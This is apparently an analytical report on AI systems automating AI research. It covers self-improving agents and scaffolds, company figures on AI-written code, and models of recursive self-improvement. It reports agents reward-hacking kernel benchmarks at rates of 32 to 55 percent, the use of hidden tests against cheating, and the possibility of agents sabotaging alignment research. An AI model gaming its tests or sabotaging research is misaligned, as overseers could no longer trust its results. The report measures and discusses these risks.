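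Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people had to propose "one-shot" methods, and because it sets the people's methods against the best of many automated attempts. Those advantages less easily explain why agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that started without them.

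Public benchmarks already measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research instead involves vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if no agent tried to sabotage the research, agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and a laboratory could train its next model in the false belief that it was safe. The two studies can't rule this out, since they used problems for which good measures existed.

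### How rarely agents change the way a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* tests whether agents can improve training code that could be reused for future models. Each of its ten tasks starts with researchers' code for training or modifying a model by a particular method, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or making a model forget chosen information. The agent has four hours on one chip to improve the code and can check its ideas with a quick, approximate test. It submits only the code, not any weights it has trained. The software then runs that code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model.

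A score of 0.1 means the new code does as well as the original, and 1.0 is the best possible result. One task is to remove weights from a language model with 6.7 billion parameters without making it much worse at predicting text. The original code leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent's code leaves it with 16.2. Their natural logarithms, the losses, are 3.98 and 2.79. The agent reduced the loss by 30 percent, so its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

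Most attempts achieved far less. The average over 290 attempts by six systems was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the code worse.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only how long the model trained, how often the software saved it, or settings such as the learning rate. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions of this second kind from 8 to 64 percent and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

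The higher scores don't prove that agents do badly because they avoid changing the learning procedure. An agent that thinks for longer may make more changes to that procedure, but it may also find more bugs and choose better settings. The 122 submissions also include changes to the training data, so fewer than 122 may contain a new learning rule. The benchmark does show that agents can improve training code that researchers use, and that the improvement remains when someone else trains a model from scratch with that code. It doesn't test whether an improved method would also help in another researcher's code.

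### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit as a procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. A self-edit could in principle be any program, but in SEAL it consists of training data and a few settings, which ordinary training software then uses to train the model.

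One experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new one. For each training puzzle, SEAL goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 15 different self-edits.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy tries to solve the puzzle's test example.
4. The software reinforces the self-edits whose copies succeeded, so that the model learns to write more like them.

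The model had only a billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on 11 puzzles. They then had it write five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of the 40 resulting copies, 29 (72.5 percent) solved their puzzle. Without the reinforcement step, the self-edits worked in 20 percent of cases, and without any self-edits the model solved none of the puzzles.

SEAL makes a model better at improving itself by training it to write more useful lessons. Its success rate at this rose from 20 to 72.5 percent, but the skill it learned is narrow. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best available training settings, and it still solved fewer of them with SEAL. Each puzzle also came with a correct answer, and without such answers a model needs another way to find out which of its lessons worked.

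#### Self-play and where its gains stop

In self-play, a model also makes up the problems. R-Zero, a method published in 2025, uses two copies of the same language model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. The Challenger earns the highest reward when the Solver's answers to a question are about evenly split. The Solver then trains on these questions, and the two copies take turns improving.

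Medium difficulty matters because this kind of reinforcement learning, like GRPO, only reinforces answers that score above their group's average. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is above average and the Solver learns nothing from that question. For a question the Solver gets right with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent. The questions must therefore get harder as the Solver improves.

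R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, which becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Suppose the Solver makes nine independent attempts at a question with two possible answers. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time, and training usually reinforces the wrong answer. With more than two possible answers, the wrong ones may split the vote, which helps the right one win, but not if the Solver consistently makes the same mistake.

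The gains stop when the majority answer is wrong on the questions that are hard enough for the model to learn from. After that, more rounds can make the model worse. Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, avoids false answers by having the model invent small programming problems and running the code to check them. It therefore works best for problems whose answers a program can check, and the model must still be able to invent new ones at the right difficulty.

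### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold can greatly affect a model's performance. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 percent with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 percent with an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 performed about the same with Anthropic's scaffold as with the open-source one.

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own scaffold. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never practical, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

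The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own code to create a new agent. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still works. Weak agents can stay in the archive because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one several edits later. Some architecture searches evaluate a design by its descendants for the same reason.

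On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, but the agents had improved the code around it, including their tools for editing files and how they handled long texts.

The method assumes that an agent that is better at fixing software is also better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable, since both are programming tasks, and the system did better than a version without self-improvement. But an agent with a high score may still produce poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. In the original system, agents could change how they programmed, but they couldn't change the search's rules for choosing parents and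 maintaining the archive.

#### AIDE² and its hidden tests

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, rewrites agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a set of tasks, such as training a model or writing a scheduling heuristic. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and tests the new version on the same tasks.

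The system uses two sets of scores to prevent cheating. While working on a task, the research agent sees only a public score. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the software scores on hidden data. The new scaffold replaces the old one only if its average hidden score is higher. Every version has the same dollar budget for the language model and experiments combined, so a new scaffold can't win by spending more.

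In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the outer loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final version chooses among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting the solution aggressively. Every fifth step, it continues the best solution with a different strategy, in case the current one has stalled. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts are cheaper, so the agent can often try more ideas for the same money.

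Some of the rewrites did nothing useful. One was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Weco replayed it on past runs, it never changed the choice. Another fixed a real bug in a hidden scoring script, which abandoned all its test cases whenever one of them failed. The fix was legitimate, but part of the higher grade may come from the script crashing less often rather than from better research.

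A system that picks the best of 99 rewrites by a hidden grade can also overfit to that grade, so Weco tested the agents on four benchmarks it had not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including one that involved improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem not included in the selection tasks. But an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final agent on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

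Weco also measured reward hacking on tasks that were not used in the search. The agents wrote kernels that had to run fast in an isolated test, and Weco checked whether the speedup remained when the kernels ran inside a real training program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the last, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. There were only 38 cases, so the last agent and the engineers' agent differed by about three cases.

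#### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

In the main run of AIDE², the engineers' agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote agents that used the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next step edited, but the engineers' agent itself stayed the same, and the agents that AIDE² discovered did none of the rewriting. The run is an example of automated improvement of a research agent, but it doesn't yet show an agent getting better at improving agents.

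Weco tested that separately, in what it calls an ignition test. The discovered agent, from step 47, and the engineers' agent each took the role of the editor for three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent may work faster, since it reached its final level after about 20 steps and the other took about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell. Weco calls the result inconclusive and says a decisive test would cost too much.

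Both averages are also close to the main run's 0.778. Perhaps these tasks leave little room for improvement with Gemini 3 Flash, in which case even a much better editor would have produced about the same average.

### Three questions for any self-improving system

People use "self-improvement" for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes both systems that revise their own answers and systems that conduct AI research. To distinguish a better result from a better way of producing AI systems, it helps to ask whether the change persists in the next model, whether it transfers to unseen tasks, and whether it improves the system that made the change.

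To test whether an improvement persists in later models, a laboratory has to apply it to a model that didn't exist during the search. Reusable code makes this test possible but doesn't guarantee that the new model will benefit. For example, AIDE²'s short summaries may matter less for a future model that handles long texts efficiently. The agents' methods against alignment failures have better evidence of persistence than most because they worked on models several times larger, although these were existing models rather than the next generation.

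Testing for transfer requires tasks that neither the agent nor the people selecting its results have used. AIDE²'s weather problem is a good example. SEAL's eight new puzzles are a weaker example because they were the same kind as the earlier ones. A PostTrainBench score is little evidence of transfer, since the agent trains for the same benchmark that produces the score.

The hardest thing to test is whether a system has become better at making improvements, because this requires comparing the old and new systems at that task. SEAL passes this test in its narrow setting. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence for coding agents, and Weco's direct test found no clear difference. None of these systems has passed all three tests for training a frontier model.

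A possible next step is to train models to be better at post-training other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds a large supply of post-training tasks so that developers can train models on records of agents doing them. To test whether this makes an agent better at post-training, a laboratory could have the old and new agents each train the same base model many times on the same budget, then compare the results on tasks that neither agent had seen.

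## How much of the work on new frontier models AI does

Companies racing to finish their next model have little reason to build it twice, with and without AI, to measure how much AI speeds up the work. They instead publish figures they can collect as they work, such as how much code AI writes, how often it completes a task and how much faster employees think they work. These figures describe AI's share of the work, which can be large without changing the pace much. Toner and colleagues define the automation of AI research and development as any use of AI that accelerates progress in it. By that definition, using AI to write all of a laboratory's code would not count if the next model were finished no sooner.

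### What Anthropic counts as Claude's code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

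The lower figure is probably an undercount. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and the remaining lines also include automatically generated code that no person typed. The company also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20 percent of that code was not Claude's, the typical engineer would have merged 1.6 times as much code per day without Claude as two years earlier, which is unlikely because engineers now mostly direct and review an agent.

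Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but the company is unlikely to have assigned anyone to it for that long. The fixes therefore made the product more reliable but did not save four years of research time.

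The 80 percent also covers the whole codebase, including the software behind the claude.ai website, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate share for the training stack. It does describe one case from training, in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Repairs like this help a laboratory finish a successor sooner and spend less on idle chips.

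Anthropic measures how often Claude completes a session without needing correction, to see how typical such successes are. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, and the rate can also change if employees bring different tasks.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because there is more code to check. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tested this on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Good engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the review is useful, but it would still have missed most of them.

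### What a fourfold gain in output would mean

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra work like the 800 fixes shouldn't inflate the answer. In that respect, the survey is a better measure than lines of code.

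The reported gain is still a guess by people who can't observe what they would have done without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR research that found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

Even if the fourfold gain for each researcher is accurate, new models may arrive less than four times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that people's work takes half the time needed to develop a successor and waiting for training runs takes the other half. By Amdahl's law, doing the work four times as fast then makes development only 1.6 times as fast. Researchers can work on other projects while they wait, but those projects also need chips.

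A large gain in output also does not mean that Claude can replace the people who report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in its July system card for Claude Opus 5.

### When Claude chooses the next step

Anthropic considers the least automated part of research to be judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing among them matters more than before.

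Anthropic tested whether Claude could propose better next steps in research than human researchers. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed several Claude models the session up to that point, and had each propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

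Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so a model could win with a fairly ordinary suggestion. In a footnote, the company reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how far Claude was from taking over such decisions. Suppose Claude won 64 percent of the decisions where researchers went astray and 20 percent of all the others. It would win more than half overall only if researchers went astray more than 68 percent of the time. If they went astray one time in five, Claude would win 29 percent.

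Claude could still be a good source of second opinions if the researcher can recognize the better suggestion. The judge had an advantage in doing so because it knew how the session ended. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same kind of moment. But with 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

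In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development was already available. He didn't expect a model to train its successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it could happen within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with a model well below the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

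### Google measured the pace as well

Google has published figures on code too, but it also looked for an effect on the pace of research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with the company's new flagship model, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

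AI writes more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, a little less than at Anthropic. The share of code changes done mostly by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Agents made far fewer changes entirely on their own. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian account of the safety report, puts the share at 7.5 percent in April and 11.9 percent in September. In the other 88 percent of September's changes, a person had to guide the agent or correct its work. People review every change before release.

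The gap between 91 and 11.9 percent shows why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of its autonomy. An engineer might explain a task, reject two attempts and adjust the third. AI would have written almost all of the final change, but the engineer may have spent all afternoon on it.

The share of fully delegated changes is growing, but five months of data are too few to predict how fast it will keep growing. It would reach half of all changes in about three and a half years if it kept gaining 0.9 percentage points a month, or in about 16 months if it kept growing by the same percentage each month.

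To measure the pace of progress, Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of Gemini's results on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The new rate is 30 percent higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

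The lack of a significant result makes a very large effect on Gemini's pace unlikely, at least up to October, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The index may be too noisy to detect a 30 percent acceleration within a few months, and an acceleration of that size would matter a great deal to a laboratory. Anthropic may get more out of its agents than Google does, but its 80 percent share of code isn't evidence of that, because Google had nearly the same share and found no clear acceleration.

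The survey covered only twelve people, and managers may know less about daily work than the engineers who do it. The respondents said that people are still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. This matches the weak spots that Anthropic describes. Argon also solved only about half of the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test.

### What Google's leaders said in public

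At a round table about Argon in October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were already helping to build the next ones. As evidence, he pointed to the smaller Flash models Google released before Argon, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*.

In an interview with the *Financial Times* at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). According to Mint, he also credited it with the faster pace of releases. He said Google would keep people in charge of the process, partly out of concern about losing control of more capable systems.

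unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview with the Google DeepMind executive gave no figure for the improvement and no full account of the training process, and that it doesn't support the idea that Gemini can develop its successor alone.

Kavukcuoglu says that in some parts of the research process, Gemini models test hypotheses, build and train small models and evaluate the results, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst*. Agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it for their own experiments, and Google wants to increase that share. Models also generate some of their training data and explore solutions that human data doesn't contain. But Kavukcuoglu acknowledges that the loop is not closed, meaning that no process produces the next Gemini automatically.

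The share of computing power that agents control could be a better measure than their share of code. Chips are scarce, and a laboratory that lets an agent use them has to take them from someone else's experiments. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, said in October that it is a sign of progress when the post-training team asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips.

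Google has not published the share of its compute that agents use, and that figure alone would not measure how independently they work. AlphaEvolve runs thousands of experiments without human approval for each one, but people choose the problem and write the evaluator. An agent that uses 5 percent of a laboratory's compute on questions it chose itself may be closer to an independent researcher than one that uses 50 percent on searches like AlphaEvolve's.

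#### Whether the two accounts fit together

Kavukcuoglu's claim covers all four Gemini 4 models, including Argon. The Argon report attributes that model's unusually good results to investment and compute. Gemini 4 Neon, which he singled out for praise, came out in November, so AI may have contributed more to it than to Argon. It's also possible that AI did contribute, but too little for Google's index to detect.

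The two accounts also serve different purposes. A finding of strong acceleration would presumably have forced Google to rate the risk from automated AI research above "low", which gave the company some reason to be cautious about making one. An executive who has to justify enormous spending has reason to present the same facts more boldly. The report deserves more weight on the size of the effect because it contains measurements.

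People also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Brin says the process is starting. Most of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees whom the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed for a report in October thought it could begin within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI's target for a true automated researcher is March 2028, after that range ends. Someone who counts AI helping with the next model can say the process began years ago, but it has not begun under a definition that requires AI to build the model alone.

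### Why a better model doesn't reveal its cause

A laboratory may release a better model sooner than expected because AI helped build it, but also because the company bought more chips, hired more people, paid for better data or finished an old project. At Google, several of these happened at about the same time. Its parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and had raised its forecast during the year. In an interview reported by Playtech.ro (*Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*), Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind's technical staff described Gemini 4 as the company's largest pre-training run so far and said the company was already seeing AI help to build better AI.

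The larger run alone could explain a lot. The capability formula of Ho, Denain and colleagues implies that a company that trained its next model with five times the usual compute could appear to jump six months ahead without better methods or help from AI. Google hasn't said how much larger the Gemini 4 run was, so nobody outside the company can subtract this effect.

The timing of the work also complicates Kavukcuoglu's explanation. He told the *Financial Times* that much of the improvement came from investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* reports that he said many of the changes in the earlier versions 3.6 and 3.7 went back a year or more. AI agents may have helped carry out these projects, but the agents in use at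 the start were older and weaker. By the same logic, any large contribution from Argon to Google's research would mostly appear in models released in 2027.

The rate of releases is weaker evidence still. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they are models designed for different purposes, such as speed or advanced research, rather than four generations that each helped to build the next.

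The short intervals between Gemini versions, which Kilpatrick treated as a sign that improvement may be getting faster, could also come from running more projects at once. If every project lasts a year, a laboratory that goes from starting one every six months to starting one every month will eventually release something every month, even though no project takes less time. Kavukcuoglu described such parallel tracks, whose results the team combines when they are ready.

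The same problem affects productivity figures for a new model. Google says Argon increased the number of code changes that agents submitted in Antigravity, its programming tool, by more than 35 percent, and cut the number that engineers later had to undo by nearly a third. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* also relays an example from the Chrome team, which used Argon to separate part of the browser's code from a section of about 6 million lines and finished months of work in weeks. Both are signs of a better programming agent, but a browser isn't part of the training stack, and people tend to give a new agent more work because it is new.

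Attribution can also understate AI's contribution. If an agent writes a faster kernel, a laboratory may use the savings for a longer training run, and its accounts will then show the improvement as extra compute. If agents prevent crashes that would have stopped a larger run, the laboratory will attribute the improvement to the run's size.

Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose extra chips alone would improve a model by 10 points, because the researchers are too busy to make full use of them. AI agents alone would also add 10 points, because they would have too few chips for their experiments. Together, they would add 50 points. Thirty of those points require both, so a company could truthfully say that most of the gain depended on AI or that most of it depended on chips.

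### What would separate AI's contribution from the rest

A laboratory could settle part of the question by publishing more about each model. The most useful details would be the compute used for the final training run and for the experiments before it, the number of researchers, the spending on data, and when work on each important change began. Outsiders could then estimate how good the model would have been if the pace of research had not changed, and compare this with the actual result.

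The laboratory could also record who proposed, carried out and checked each change, and then remove the changes one at a time from a smaller model, as Gundlach and colleagues did with older improvements. If all the new methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3, and the ones AI proposed accounted for a factor of 1.2, the AI's share on a logarithmic scale would be ln 1.2/ln 3, or about 17 percent. This would distinguish new ideas from help with carrying them out, but it wouldn't show how much time the help saved or whether a person would have had the same idea a month later.

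To measure time saved, a laboratory would need to run an experiment. It could take a set of planned research projects and randomly assign each team either the newest model or one from a year earlier. All teams would get the same number of chips, and judges who didn't know which model a team had used would decide when the team had reached its goal.

If the Anthropic employees' fourfold estimate is about right, the company could test it with a small experiment of this kind. Suppose that similar projects commonly differ in length by a factor of two for other reasons. About ten projects would then give a good chance of detecting a fourfold speedup. Detecting a 30 percent speedup, the size of the difference in Google's index, would take more than 200 projects, so Google would have trouble confirming or ruling out an effect that small this way.

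The experiment would probably underestimate AI's total effect, because teams with the older model would still use code and tools that newer models had written for the whole company. It would also measure only individual projects. A laboratory can finish these faster without getting a better successor model if the projects don't matter much or all have to wait for the same training run.

A closer test would have people train a new model. A laboratory could give ten teams of four people a month and an equal supply of chips to train the best small language model they can. Half the teams would use the newest AI and half an older one. At the roughly $156 an hour that METR assumed for expert work, the labor would cost about $1 million, less than a third of the price of the K2 flagship's pre-training run. The laboratory would have to score the models on tests that no team had seen, because agents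 are good at raising the scores they can check. It could then repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI. The results would apply directly only to small models, where a team loses a few hours to a failed training run instead of several months.

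## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

An improvement is recursive only to the extent that it makes later improvements come faster. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This saved money, but the rule was recursive only if it also made Google's next improvement arrive sooner. If that improvement came one day sooner, the rule was slightly recursive.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean such different things that two researchers at METR (2026) prefer to ask how strong the feedback is from one model to the next.

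### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that a gain speeds up research enough to bring about a further gain k times as large, which brings about another one k times as large again, and so on. If the original gain counts as 1 and k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.1, feedback adds 11 percent to the original gain. With k = 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain, and with k = 0.9 it increases the gain tenfold. At k = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

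How soon this happens depends on how long a round takes. The table gives the total one year after the original gain.

| k | Total in the end | After a year of six-month rounds | After a year of one-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | no limit | 3 | 13 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 3.3 | 25 |

If each round takes six months, k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 give similar results after a year, although only the process with k = 0.9 will eventually level off. Google's index of Gemini's progress was too noisy to confirm a 30 percent acceleration, so a laboratory might not know for a long time which process it has.

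A round takes months for AlphaEvolve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the length of a round, which it calls the generation time, rapidly shrinks towards zero. Only 20 six-month rounds fit into ten years, however much each achieves.

### When AI does all the research

The series takes k as given. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works out what k depends on. The paper assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only better software can speed up progress.

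In one example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the last, so if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If the doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers instead, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress then slows down, even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling.

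The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dS/dt = δ R^λ S^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, S is the quality of the software, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson combine these effects in one number, r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Here, r equals λ/β.

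If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

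Eth and Davidson give two examples in which the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and all later ones would fit into the first three months, though some physical limit would stop the process before then. The first example is perhaps more surprising, because software improves so much in a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

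The calculation leaves out the time needed to train each new model. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also make training runs shorter. This saves time only if a laboratory uses the better algorithms to shorten its runs. DeepMind instead used its Chinchilla discovery to train a better model with the same compute. In a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a runaway process even with full automation.

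The threshold for r is higher while people still do much of the research. Suppose making the software 1 percent better raises research effort by m percent. That extra effort eventually makes the software another r × m percent better, so the k in the series is r × m. r alone decides the outcome only when AI does all the research and m reaches 1. If r = 3 and m = 0.1, k is 0.3, and feedback adds less than half the original gain in total.

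### What researchers have measured

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the staff of leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors gives an r of 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson looked at several fields of software. Davidson and Houlden looked at computer vision in a follow-up study. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. The last column of the table uses the formula above, with λ = 1.

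| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none | 1 to 4 | 59 to 100% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 89% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 115% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 72% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 87% |
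| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 96% |

Most central values of r are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also share a weakness, because laboratories were buying many more chips while they hired more researchers. If the extra chips produced part of the progress by allowing larger experiments, an estimate that counts only researchers attributes that progress to the researchers, and r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

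### Whether more researchers help without more chips

An AI system may propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but a laboratory still needs chips to test them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well more of one input makes up for a lack of another. In a restaurant with one oven, extra cooks get more done if much of the menu is salad, but they don't help if every dish has to go through the oven.

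Suppose that chips and research labor matter equally at first, and that AI then increases the labor a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. In the standard formula, effective research effort rises as follows:

- With σ = 0, it doesn't rise at all.
- With σ = 0.5, it roughly doubles, and even unlimited labor could not do more than double it.
- With σ = 1, it rises tenfold.
- With σ = 2.58, it rises about 35-fold.

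Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

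Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, data from the same companies gave an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

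If σ is 2.58, a software explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, and an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

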